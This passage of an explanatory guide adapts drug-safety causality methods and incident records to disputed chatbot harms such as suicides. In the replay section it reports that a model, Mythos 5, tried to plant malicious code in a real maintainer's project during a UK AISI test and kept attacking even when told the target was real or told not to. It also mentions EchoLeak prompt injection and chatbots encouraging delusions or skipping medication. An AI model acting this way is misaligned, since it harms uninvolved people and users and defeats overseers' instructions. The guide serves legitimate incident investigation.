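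No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that families were still finding out in court whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is an earlier lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, brought against the company behind Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims proceed. At that stage, a US judge normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a claim. An assessor should not read such a ruling as a finding that the chatbot contributed to the death.

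### Matching explanations to records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a paper by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, sets out which records could test each explanation. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, but much of it also applies to chatbots. It describes three kinds of factor. System factors come from how developers built the system and stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors come from the particular task and surroundings. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in what the system did, and the term does not imply that it thinks like a person.

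The table applies the framework to the constructed case. The explanations in the third column are hypothetical.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | Possible explanation in the constructed case | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to users and tools | Training rewarded the chatbot for agreeing with users | Standing instructions, system documentation, change logs, logs from safety filters |
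| Contextual | The task, the available tools, and the information the system received | The man never told the chatbot about his depression | His messages, any web pages or files the chatbot read, records of its tools |
| Cognitive error | A failure to observe, understand, decide or act properly | The chatbot overlooked a sign of distress | Its replies and its reasoning traces, the text it generated on the way to an answer |

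Several explanations of an incident can be true at once. Ezell and colleagues see incidents as chains in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the harm. Reasoning traces can provide evidence about the system factors, the contextual factors and the error, but they don't always reflect how a model reached its output.

EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the limits of public information. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could name plausible factors of each kind from the public advisories, but they couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Those two faults need different repairs, and investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts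 and the reasoning traces to tell which one occurred.

These records may not last long. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation, according to Ezell and colleagues. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage. If the chatbot's developer in the constructed case kept logs for 30 days, a request made on the day the man died would recover only about the last of the four months. His own account or phone might hold the rest, so the assessor should ask the family to preserve both.

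Where logs survive, there may be too many to read. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), a review of 35 sources, describes one study of chat logs with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 82 per conversation. Picking out the worst lines would be quick but misleading. Morrin and colleagues recommend following the whole dialogue turn by turn, and describe a test that scores each reply from 0 to 2 for confirming a delusion and again for enabling harm, and also scores whether it offered help. An assessor could test both the family's claim and the company's by scoring the surviving logs in a similar way and checking whether encouragement became more common and pointers to help rarer over the four months.

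The order of messages matters as much as their number. KQED's article describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died. His father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had written about a "flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. An assessor would want to know whether he or the chatbot used the word first, and whether he finished the painting before those sessions.

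The framework of Ezell and colleagues mainly helps explain why a system behaved as it did. When an agent wipes a hard drive, explaining its behavior almost fully explains the harm, because the agent's action was the harm. In the constructed case, the chatbot's words could have led to the man's death only through his own decision, and no system log records why he made it.

### When illness and chatbot use drive each other

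The man's depression, the most obvious alternative cause, may have acted together with the chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a loop in which a person who is lonely or sleeping badly talks to the chatbot more. The chatbot affirms what they write, they withdraw from people who might have disagreed, and they return to the chatbot in a worse state. On this view, the cause is an interaction between the person, the platform and the circumstances, rather than any one of them alone.

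An assessor can therefore find both that the man was already ill and that the chatbot contributed. If his illness drove him to the chatbot and the chatbot then deepened it, the chatbot contributed, because making a harm worse is a contribution. The company's argument works only if his illness lengthened the conversations without being affected by them.

Surveys taken at a single moment can't separate these patterns. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students in which moderate to severe depression was more common among chatbot users than among other students. We would expect this result if chatbots cause depression, if depressed students seek out chatbots, or if both are true.

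A detailed timeline can be more informative. Olisaeloka and colleagues advise clinicians to ask what patients use a chatbot for, and whether their use clusters around sleeplessness, intoxication or acute stress. With dates, the answers give some indication of which way the influence ran. If the man's longest sessions came after his worst nights, the illness was probably increasing his use. If his sleep and mood got worse after long sessions, the use was probably affecting the illness. Many cases would show both. Something else, such as losing a job, could also have led him to use the chatbot and worsened his depression at the same time.

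Sometimes a chatbot affects an illness by influencing its treatment. Abesadze and colleagues describe a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who spent hours a day with a chatbot. It validated his fear of medication and encouraged him not to take it, and to his doctors the illness seemed resistant to treatment. An assessor who listed "psychosis" and "missed medication" as rival causes and subtracted points for each would overlook the chatbot's role in the missed medication.

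### Replay as a partial rechallenge

A rechallenge restarts an exposure to see whether the effect returns. It would be unethical to try this with a suicidal person and a chatbot, but an investigator can use a replay as a but-for test of the system's behaviour. They restart the same system from the same point many times with one fact changed, and compare how often it behaves in the suspected way with and without the change.

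The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, used replay to investigate an incident in one of its own cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI says nobody was harmed. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so one explanation was that it lacked evidence that they were real.

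Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). They took the model's summary of its own work from just before it submitted the code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The model then continued the task, while a simulator with no internet access generated the responses to its actions.

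The model continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 additions supplying the missing information. When the researchers separately asked it about the attack, about four additions were enough for it to answer more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. The lack of information therefore doesn't seem to have been a but-for cause of the attack. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack to the 16 additions had a much larger effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

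A replay must use the model version involved in the incident. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. An investigator with only the newer model might have concluded that such an attack was almost impossible. Mythos 5.1 also recognised more often that its conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

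Replaying a conversation also takes many runs, because a single run with nothing wrong in it shows very little. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If a behaviour appears in about a fifth of runs, a single replay will miss it about four times out of five, and ten replays will all miss it about one time in ten.

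The replays changed only what the model had read, so they could not show how much the setting contributed. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, without which the model could not have reached the maintainer, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) counts the model's failure to act as intended among the contributions to the incident and says that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how a model behaves.

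Caution is also needed because the models sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation, and because UK AISI was examining its own incident, with Anthropic's cooperation. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it noticed the simulation too often. Anthropic published a separate analysis at the same time, and UK AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for further review. Few families in a dispute with a chatbot company could arrange anything similar.

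In the constructed case, an investigator could take a message in which the man described his despair and have the same version of the chatbot answer it 100 times with the full conversation history and 100 times in a fresh conversation. If it encouraged him in 40 of the long versions and 5 of the fresh ones, the long history would have made encouragement much more likely. A difference like this is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, according to Morrin and colleagues. In one of OpenAI's own tests, an August 2025 model gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages grew. A replay in a fresh conversation alone could therefore clear a chatbot that had behaved badly.

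However, the experiment would test only the system's behaviour, not how the encouragement affected the man. It also can't follow the conversation far, because he would have answered a different reply with a different message, and we could only guess what he would have written. Morrin and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, since two people can write similar things in very different states. They recommend combining analysis of the text with measures of the person, such as sleep, behaviour and willingness to consider contrary evidence. After a death, the nearest substitutes for those measures are medical notes and relatives' memories.

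The sixth step also requires a realistic alternative to what the chatbot did. In their complaint, the Raines present the old rule of refusing to discuss self-harm as the protection that OpenAI removed, and it may have been one. But Morrin and colleagues point out that abruptly ending such a conversation may cause harm. In psychotherapy, premature endings are associated with poorer outcomes, and on crisis lines, people often improve during a supported conversation. They add that this evidence doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. An assessor who compares encouragement with a refusal might reach a different answer from one who compares it with a chatbot that kept talking, disagreed with the man and put him in touch with a person.

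### Naranjo's questions applied to AI

The Naranjo scale, a ten-question form used in drug safety, is a quick way to check which kinds of evidence an AI case has. The table adapts each question to AI and scores the constructed case, assuming that the surviving logs show some encouragement.

| | Question for an AI case | Does it survive the translation? | Constructed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do conclusive reports show that such systems can cause this harm? | Yes, if those systems were similar enough | 0 |
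| 2 | Did the harm follow use of the system? | Yes, but it means little for products people use daily | +2 |
| 3 | Did the harm ease when the person stopped using the system? | Only for harms that can fade | 0 |
| 4 | Did it return when they started again? | Only for harms that can recur, and seldom on purpose | 0 |
| 5 | Could other causes have produced the harm on their own? | Yes, and it is usually what the parties dispute | −1 |
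| 6 | Did it return with a placebo? | No, a chatbot has no obvious placebo | 0 |
| 7 | Was the exposure at a known toxic level? | No, nobody has established one | 0 |
| 8 | Was the harm worse with heavier use? | Partly, because users choose how much they use it | +1 |
| 9 | Did the person react similarly to this or a similar system before? | Yes | 0 |
| 10 | Does objective evidence confirm what happened? | Yes, but the harm and the system's behaviour need separate answers | +1 |
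| | Total | | 3, "possible" |

The total depends on question 5. Depression can lead to suicide without any chatbot, so the literal answer is "yes", and the case loses a point. If the assessor decided that this man's depression would not have led to suicide without the chatbot, the answer would be "no" and the total would rise to 6, or "probable". "Do not know" would give 4, which is still "possible". The answer to this disputed question alone can change the category, so the assessor still has to resolve the original disagreement.

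The score also responds poorly to better evidence. If someone recovered the missing logs and they showed encouragement every day for four months, the total would still be 3, because the case already has the point for question 10 and question 5 is about the depression.

The man's death rules out dechallenge and rechallenge, since nobody can see whether the harm fades when use stops. Those questions are worth up to three points together, and the placebo and toxicity questions, which have no workable equivalent for a chatbot, are worth another two. That leaves a maximum of 8 points, and "definite" starts at 9, so a death like this can't be rated "definite". An assessor could still look for a natural dechallenge, a period when the man stopped using the chatbot and his distress eased. For example, if his relatives remember him improving during two weeks without his phone, that would help show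 whether the chatbot was making his depression worse.

People who survive can provide such evidence, but other changes usually confound it. According to the summary by Abesadze and colleagues, the 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother relapsed after she stopped her medication, while she was still using AI. An assessor in a hurry might give two points for rechallenge, although stopping the medication could explain the relapse. The 19-year-old man improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness, worked on reducing the harm from his chatbot use and restored his contact with people. Because these changes were made together, his improvement can't show whether any one of them worked.

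Question 8 has a different weakness, because the man decided how long to talk, whereas a doctor usually decides the dose of a drug. The longer conversations therefore fit either side's account. Without the point from question 8, the total is 2 or 5, depending on the answer to question 5, so the case would still be "possible" or "probable".

Question 7 can occasionally apply indirectly. Abesadze and colleagues include the case of a 60-year-old man who used sodium bromide as a salt substitute after a chatbot gave him false medical information, and who developed paranoia and hallucinations. A blood test can help establish that bromide made such a patient ill. The remaining question is what the chatbot told him, and the logs could show that. An assessor can often make progress by splitting a case into causal links like these and testing each one.

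This exercise illustrates how the scale works but does not validate it for AI. Naranjo and colleagues chose the points for drugs, and nobody has compared AI scores with a set of cases whose causes are known. An example suggests that the points don't transfer well. Suppose lightning kills a woman who used a chatbot that morning. Her death followed her use (+2), another cause explains it (−1), and there is objective evidence that she died (+1). Her total of 2 makes the chatbot a "possible" cause of her death. If she had taken an antibiotic that morning, it would get the same score, but drug safety assessors seldom receive such a report because somebody has to suspect the drug first. A database that collected every death among chatbot users would contain many such reports.

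It therefore seems better to use the remaining questions as a checklist, without calculating a score. For the constructed case, the assessor might record encouragement of suicidal thoughts as the suspected role at the seventh step, with "possible" as the confidence. The size of the contribution would be unknown, because part of the record is missing and nobody was measuring the man's state of mind. Medical notes from before the four months could change that assessment, and so could the missing logs. If the surviving logs covered only the first week, the assessor would have almost no evidence from the period that matters, and the right answer would be "unassessable".

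## Writing a record that keeps the uncertainty

A verdict of "possible" or "unassessable" helps later readers only if they can see who reached it, on what evidence, and who disagreed. The record below keeps these in separate fields. It combines practices from drug safety, air accident investigation, device reporting and AI incident databases. No organisation has adopted it as a standard, and nobody has tested it.

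| Field | What the assessor enters | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm verified | Yes, no or disputed, with the source | Treating an alleged harm as a fact, or doubting a death that everybody accepts |
| Involvement verified | Yes, no or disputed, with the product, model and version | Debating the contribution of a system that nobody used, or blaming the wrong version |
| Roles | One or more, such as wrong output, failure to act or overreliance | Choosing one role and losing the others |
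| Contribution rating | Established, probable, possible, unlikely or unassessable | Reading involvement as contribution |
| Size of contribution | Large, small or unknown, with a reason | Reading high confidence as a large effect |
| Completeness of evidence | What the assessor had, what is missing and why | Treating missing evidence as evidence of no contribution |
| Strongest rival cause | The best explanation without the system, and whether it could have acted together with the system | Ignoring an earlier illness, or letting any earlier illness clear the system |
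| Assessor, method and date | Who judged the case, how and when | Giving a quick reading of one news report the same weight as a review of the logs |
| Parties' positions | Each party's own statement, with its date | Presenting one side's account as neutral |
| Revision history | Every earlier entry, with the reason for each change | Losing the first judgement, so that nobody can check how often first judgements change |

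The harm field should also accept a range of dates. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Nobody can say exactly when that harm began or ended. It would help if reporters marked each answer as known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues suggest.

The contribution rating expresses how confident the assessor is that the system contributed at all.

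| Rating | Meaning | Rough likelihood of a contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Established | No reasonable account of the harm leaves the system out | 95% or more |
| Probable | A contribution explains the evidence clearly better than the alternatives do | 66% to 95% |
| Possible | Evidence from the case supports a contribution, but another explanation fits about as well | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | The assessor has enough evidence to judge, and it points away from a contribution | Less than 33% |
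| Unassessable | The assessor has too little evidence to judge | No figure |

Australian air accident investigators use the 66% threshold for "probably". The 33% threshold mirrors it, so "unlikely" means the system probably did not contribute. The 95% threshold is more arbitrary. Assessors shouldn't treat these figures as measurements.

"Unassessable" is a judgement that somebody has made after looking at the case. If nobody has looked, the field should read "not assessed".

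### How drug reports store conflicting opinions

The closest working model is E2B(R3), the ICH's format for exchanging drug safety reports electronically between companies and regulators. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, publishes the specification as EMA's *ICH guideline E2B (R3) on electronic transmission of individual case safety reports* (2013). Each drug has its own block in the report, and each block can hold a separate assessment for every reaction. An assessment consists of four fields:

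- Reaction(s) / event(s) assessed (G.k.9.i.1)
- Source of assessment (G.k.9.i.2.r.1)
- Method of assessment (G.k.9.i.2.r.2)
- Result of assessment (G.k.9.i.2.r.3)

The "r" means that the last three fields can repeat, so several people can assess the same drug and reaction, or one person can use several methods. EMA illustrates this with a patient who had three adverse events. The person who reported them judged two by overall impression, and the company assessed all three with both an algorithm and a Bayesian calculation. The report therefore contains eight assessments.

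| Event | Reporter's overall impression | Company's algorithm | Company's Bayesian calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Related | Possibly related | 0.76 |
| 2 | Not related | Possibly related | 0.48 |
| 3 | No assessment | Unlikely related | 0.22 |

The company is more sceptical than the reporter about the first event and less sceptical about the second. They don't have to agree before the report goes out. The format has separate comment fields for the reporter (H.2) and the sender (H.4), who is often the drug company, and the sender can use H.4 to describe a disagreement. In the previous version of the format, the sender had 2,000 characters and the reporter only 500, but both now have 20,000, according to an ICH training module (2026). An AI incident record should likewise give a family as much space for comments as a company.

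The format also helps readers tell whether a report changed because of new evidence or because the company reconsidered its judgment. Every version of a report has its own creation date (C.1.2), which serves as a version number. A second date (C.1.5) changes only when a source supplies new information. If the company revises its causality assessment without new information, it keeps the second date the same, marks the report as an amendment and gives a reason (C.1.11).

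Codes called "null flavors", which are new in this version, also record why information is missing. They distinguish information that nobody asked for, information that somebody asked for but didn't get, and information that the sender has withheld, for example for privacy. These distinctions would be valuable for chat logs, but an AI record would need one more code, for logs that somebody has deleted.

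E2B(R3) has weaknesses that an AI record should not copy. The assessment fields are optional and accept free text, so one company can write "possibly related" where another writes "0.48", which makes the results hard to combine. South Korea addresses this in its own reports with a fixed list of results. Oracle's *Regional Causality Assessment (G.k.9.i) for post-marketed Domestic cases and Study cases*, a software manual, lists the six WHO-UMC categories among the allowed values, with separate codes for "unlikely" and "unassessable". An organisation that passes on another's report may also update the assessments in it, even without new information about the case. An AI record should let people add assessments but not replace those made by others.

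These field codes come from version 5.01 of the specification. *Package 1.08* from PMDA, Japan's drug regulator, includes version 5.02, so anyone building on the codes should check the latest specification.

### The chatbot case at three dates

The table fills in the record for the constructed chatbot case at three dates. The later developments are invented too.

| Field | Day 4: first news report | Month 8: release of logs | Month 30: court finding |
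|---|---|---|---|
| Harm verified | Yes, both sides accept the death | Yes, death certificate | Same |
| Involvement verified | Yes, but version unknown | Yes, two versions, with dates | Same |
| Roles | Encouragement of suicidal thoughts (alleged) | Encouragement of suicidal thoughts (in the logs) | Same |
| Contribution rating | Unassessable | Possible | Probable |
| Size of contribution | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
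| Completeness of evidence | Logs and medical notes requested | Some logs from all four months; the rest deleted; medical notes withheld | Medical notes added; deleted logs still missing |
| Strongest rival cause | Earlier depression, alone or together with the chatbot | Same | Same |
| Family's position | The chatbot encouraged him | Same, citing particular messages | Same |
| Company's position | His depression came first, and the chatbot repeatedly pointed him to help | Same, citing other messages | Same, and it will appeal |

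The remaining two fields, on who assessed the case and how the record has changed, work best as a single list to which entries are added but never removed. By month 30, the list contains seven entries.

| Date | Source | Method | Result | Reason for entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | Family | Own account | Contributed | Statement to a newspaper |
| Day 4 | Company | Own account | Did not contribute | Statement to the same newspaper |
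| Day 4 | Database editor | Reading of one news report | Unassessable | First entry |
| Month 8 | First reviewer | Step-by-step review | Possible | New evidence: logs |
| Month 8 | Second reviewer | Step-by-step review | Unassessable | Dissent: too many logs missing |
| Month 30 | Court | Civil trial, balance of probabilities | Contributed | Judgment |
| Month 30 | Both reviewers | Step-by-step review | Probable | New evidence: medical notes |

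The reviewers raised the rating because the trial made the man's medical notes public, not because the family won. The notes showed that his depression had been stable for two years and became worse within weeks of his first long conversations. The reviewers stopped short of "established" because many logs are gone and something else in his life could have caused both the long conversations and the decline.

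A reader at month 30 can still see that one reviewer thought the evidence too thin at month 8. If the court of appeal later rejects the medical evidence, that dissent will seem better justified. Analysts also need a single rating per case for counts, which should be the latest one from the database's own assessors, with any dissent marked. In month 8, the first reviewer's "possible" would have been the main rating, provided the database's staff had named that person as lead reviewer before either reviewer started. Without that rule, the staff could choose whichever rating they preferred.

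### Missing logs, denials and settlements

The hardest choice is often between "possible", "unlikely" and "unassessable". An assessor who chooses "possible" should be able to cite some evidence of what this system did in this case during the relevant period. Research showing that chatbots sometimes encourage delusions isn't enough. To choose "unlikely", the assessor needs evidence against a contribution, such as complete logs with nothing relevant in them. An assessor who has neither should choose "unassessable".

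A relative's account can count as evidence, depending on how the relative knows. A sister who read the messages on her brother's phone is a witness to what the chatbot wrote. If she only knows that he used it a lot and then died, she is inferring the chatbot's role in his death, which is what the assessor is trying to establish. The first news report in the constructed case did not explain how the family knew, so the editor chose "unassessable".

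A company could exploit this rule by withholding its logs to keep the rating at "unassessable". It would be better to write "company holds the logs and declined to release them" in the completeness field, and let readers draw their own conclusions, than to raise the rating as a punishment. The company may have a legitimate reason for withholding the logs, such as the privacy of other people in the conversations.

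A company's denial belongs with the parties' positions. It doesn't lower the rating by itself, but the reasons behind it may. The assessor can check a rival cause, such as "his depression came first", against medical notes, and a claim such as "the chatbot pointed him to help" against the logs. Likewise, a family's certainty doesn't raise the rating, but messages the family produces might. If the company has made no statement, the assessor should record whether anybody asked for one.

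A settlement without an admission shouldn't change the rating. Companies settle partly to avoid legal costs and publicity, and families may settle because they can't afford to continue. The assessor records the settlement in the revision history and, if it seals documents the assessor had hoped to see, also updates the completeness field. Documents that become public because of the lawsuit are treated like any other evidence.

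Court findings need more care, because a court may answer a different question. It can reject a claim because the company owed the man no duty, without deciding whether the chatbot contributed. Even a finding that the chatbot contributed doesn't automatically justify "probable". A civil judge who thought a contribution 55% likely could find for the family, and "possible" could still be the correct rating in the record.

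For every change, the assessor should add a dated entry and state whether the reason is new evidence or a second look at the old evidence. If an entry turns out to have been wrong from the start, perhaps because the man never used the chatbot, the database should mark it as void and leave it visible with an explanation. Personal information is an exception. A family may reasonably want private messages taken down, and the database can remove them while keeping the ratings and dates.

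### Several systems and several reports

Some harms involve more than one AI system. The OECD's reporting framework includes a question about this, but Sidhu and colleagues list capturing each system's contribution as an open problem. Drug reports offer a partial solution. If the reporter suspects that two drugs interacted, EMA instructs the sender to label both as "interacting", and each drug keeps its own block and assessments.

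Suppose a clinic's chatbot wrongly rates a woman's symptoms as minor, and a separate scheduling system gives patients with minor symptoms the latest appointments. She waits five weeks and her illness gets much worse. The record should have one row for each system, with its own role and rating, and another row for the combination. The chatbot's row should say that it produced a wrong output. The scheduling system's row should say that it worked as designed but turned that output into a delay. If the assessor rated only the scheduling system, the record would suggest that the clinic should fix that system.

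The row for the combination is essential when either system alone would have been enough to cause the harm. In the earlier example of the bank's two fraud checks, the assessor can rate the pair's contribution as "established" and note that either flag would have frozen the account.

A database may also receive several reports of one event, such as a death reported by a newspaper, a relative and a company. EU drug regulators handle duplicates by creating a master case that lists the identification numbers of the original reports, according to the European Medicines Agency's guide to European reporting. If the reports turn out to concern different patients, the system voids the master case. AI incident databases could do the same, which would also preserve the differences between the accounts.

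Similar events involving different people need a looser link. The AI Incident Database has proposed grouping some of them as "variants", which must share "the same causative factors" as a known incident, according to Paeth and colleagues. That works for a translation error that anyone can reproduce, but grouping two disputed suicides this way would assume a shared cause that is still in dispute. Drug reports have a simpler field (C.1.10.r) for identifying other reports that should be evaluated together, and the sender explains the link in the comments.

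### Testing the ratings on 50 cases

Before relying on the ratings, a database should check whether two people who read the same file choose the same one. Suppose two coders independently rate 50 cases and agree on 36, or 72%. Suppose also that, given how often each coder uses each rating, they would agree on 35% by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then:

(0.72 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.37 / 0.65 ≈ 0.57

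This is moderate agreement, within the range found in drug safety studies for the WHO-UMC categories. But with only 50 cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.38 to 0.76, so the true agreement could be mediocre or quite good.

The 14 disagreements are more useful than the kappa. The table gives one pattern that fits the figures above, with the simplifying assumption that both coders use each rating equally often.

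| Rating | Times each coder used it | Cases where both chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 1 | 1 |
| Probable | 7 | 5 |
| Possible | 26 | 20 |
| Unlikely | 5 | 4 |
| Unassessable | 11 | 6 |

"Unassessable" is the least reliable category. When one coder chose it, the other agreed only 6 times out of 11. In this example, 10 of the 14 disagreements are between "unassessable" and "possible".

Merging those two ratings would be the easiest fix. The coders would then agree on 46 of the 50 cases, and kappa would rise to about 0.81. But the merged category would no longer distinguish a case with balanced evidence from one with hardly any, and preserving that difference is much of the reason for keeping the record.

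Splitting the decision in two would be better. The coders would first decide whether there is enough evidence to judge, using the rule about citing evidence from the case, and rate the contribution only if there is. They should discuss the 10 disagreements, rewrite the instructions and test them on 50 new cases, since they would remember the old ones. The new sample should include more clear cases, because a single "established" case can't show whether that category works.

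If coders still can't agree on when to use a category after a second attempt, the database should stop publishing counts that depend on it. It could publish a combined total for "probable" and "possible" and keep the separate ratings in the records. It could replace the "unassessable" rating with a list of the available evidence, which coders should find easier to agree on. If coders disagree about whether the harm occurred or which system was in use, the problem is probably in the case files or the instructions, and changing the rating scale will not help.

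### Objections

Most people who report an incident shouldn't have to fill in the ten fields, which are a lot to ask of a grieving relative or a volunteer editor. A valid drug report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, an event and a suspect drug, and an AI report could start with the equivalent. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that first reports ask only for what reporters can reasonably provide, and that detailed causal analysis follow if necessary. The database's staff would do the rating.

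That shifts the work to the staff. If the extra fields took an editor 20 minutes per incident, the 362 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025 would have required about 120 hours, which seems manageable. A proper review of thousands of messages could take days for a single case, so a database could complete only a few each year, and most entries would be based on news reports. An automated monitor that records hundreds of incidents a month should leave most ratings at "not assessed" instead of guessing.

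A more fundamental objection is that the ratings create false precision. Nobody can tell a 64% chance that a chatbot contributed to a death from a 68% chance, yet the two fall on different sides of a threshold. This is a good reason not to publish percentages for individual cases, but undefined words can hide differences between cases. In the drug example above, the company's algorithm gave "possibly related" both for an event that its Bayesian calculation put at 0.76 and for one that it put at 0.48. Someone who read only the words would not know that the company's other method had separated the two events. With a rough definition, two assessors can tell whether they disagree about the case or only use a word differently.

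Most cases may also end up as "possible", as 26 of the 50 did in the example. If 90% did, the rating would be nearly useless for deciding which cases to investigate, but the other fields would still distinguish them. A "possible" case with complete logs and a strong rival cause probably won't get any clearer, while another might be resolved by requesting logs the company still holds. An investigator with limited time should start with the second case. Pushing cases into "probable" or "unlikely" to make the table look more informative would be worse than leaving most of them as "possible".

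Publishing a rating of the system's causal role carries legal risk. A company may threaten to sue a database that rates its product a "probable" contributor to a death, and a small nonprofit might give in even if it would have won. A company's lawyers could also quote an "unlikely" rating against the family of the person who died. A statement that the rating is not a finding of fault, like the no-admission rule for US device reports, may help, and so may publishing the evidence and reasons beside the rating. Neither guarantees protection, and the law differs between countries. A cautious database could publish the other fields and hold back the rating until a lawyer has reviewed it, but some readers would then judge the system's role from the headline.

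## Counting disputed cases without inflating or dismissing them

Once every record has a rating, someone will want to know how many harms AI contributed to that year. Consider a hypothetical database of 100 distinct cases, where assessors have given each case one of the five confidence ratings.

| Rating | Cases | Weight | Expected contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 12 | 0.95 | 11.4 |
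| Probable | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 |
| Possible | 30 | 0.35 | 10.5 |
| Unlikely | 18 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Unassessable | 20 | None | 0 to 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 37.7 to 57.7 |

A campaigner could cite this database to report 100 harms from AI, and a company could cite it to report 12. The campaigner's total would include 18 cases in which the evidence suggests that AI did not contribute. The company would be treating the other 88 cases as if AI had played no part, although AI probably contributed to 20 of them.

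A weighted total avoids both inflating and dismissing disputed cases. Each case is weighted by the assumed probability that AI contributed to a case with that rating, and the weights add up to an expected 37.7 cases where AI contributed. This total leaves out the unassessable cases, and would rise to 57.7 if AI contributed to all of them.

The range reflects the uncertainty better than a single total, because cases with missing logs may differ from the rest. A company might have deleted the most damaging logs, or a family with a weak claim might have had nothing to show. Giving the unassessable cases the average weight of the others, about 0.47, would produce a total of 47.1, but it would assume that the two groups are alike on average.

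### What the weights assume

The weights are guesses until somebody checks them. Three of the four are at or near the bottom of the range for their rating. For example, "possible" covers likelihoods from 33% to 66%, and its weight is 0.35. The same cases would total 34.5 if every weight were at the bottom of its range and 56.7 if every weight were at the top.

A weight of 0.7 for cases rated "probable" is calibrated if AI contributed to about 70 of every 100 of them. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities by counting rainy days, but incident assessors seldom learn the true cause. The nearest substitute is to look at cases where missing logs or medical notes turned up later. If assessors first rated 40 such cases "possible" and then moved 24 of them to "probable" or "established", a weight of 0.35 for "possible" is probably too low. This check is imperfect because such evidence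 often emerges through lawsuits, which are not a random sample of cases, and because the later rating is still an opinion.

The margin of error is also easy to understate, because the ratings share assumptions. If the 80 rated cases were independent, the true number would probably be within about 7 of 37.7. But if a chatbot's encouragement hardly ever changes what a suicidal person does, many of the ratings would be too high, and the total could be off by more than 7.

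A database should publish the number of cases in each tier beside any weighted total. Readers who disagree with the weights can then substitute their own. They can't do this with the total alone, since a total of 37.7 could come from about 40 established cases or from 377 unlikely ones.

### A year of heavy publicity

Suppose AI does as much harm the following year, but a famous lawsuit prompts people to report twice as many cases. Most of the extra reports rest on a short news story or a relative's memory.

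| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 12 | 12 |
| Probable | 20 | 25 |
| Possible | 30 | 68 |
| Unlikely | 18 | 35 |
| Unassessable | 20 | 60 |
| All cases | 100 | 200 |
| Weighted total, without unassessable cases | 37.7 | 56.2 |

The number of cases doubles while the number of established cases stays the same. The weighted total rises by about half. Weighting corrects for weak evidence, but the total still estimates contributions only among recorded cases, so it grows when publicity brings more cases to light.

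The number of established cases can stay flat even when harm changes. A database with enough staff for a dozen thorough reviews a year might establish that an AI system contributed to harm in about a dozen cases, however much harm there was.

How hard editors search has a similar effect to publicity. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database for May to July 2026, up 36% from the 109 listed for the previous three months. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton, an editor of the database, decided to look for older cases there that the international press had missed. Other new entries describe events from as far back as 2020. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

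A few people can have a large influence on such a database. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four people had submitted about half of its 657 incidents by May 2024. One of them, Atherton, had submitted 149. If one of the four had stopped submitting for a year, the total might have been lower without any change in AI.

### Several reports of one death

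The invented cases were all distinct, but real reports often overlap. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) traced 71 news articles about psychiatric crises after chatbot use to 36 cases. Of the 61 articles whose causal wording was coded, 33 used "alleged", 14 used "contributed to" and 5 used "caused". The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 articles, and police or medical documents in only one.

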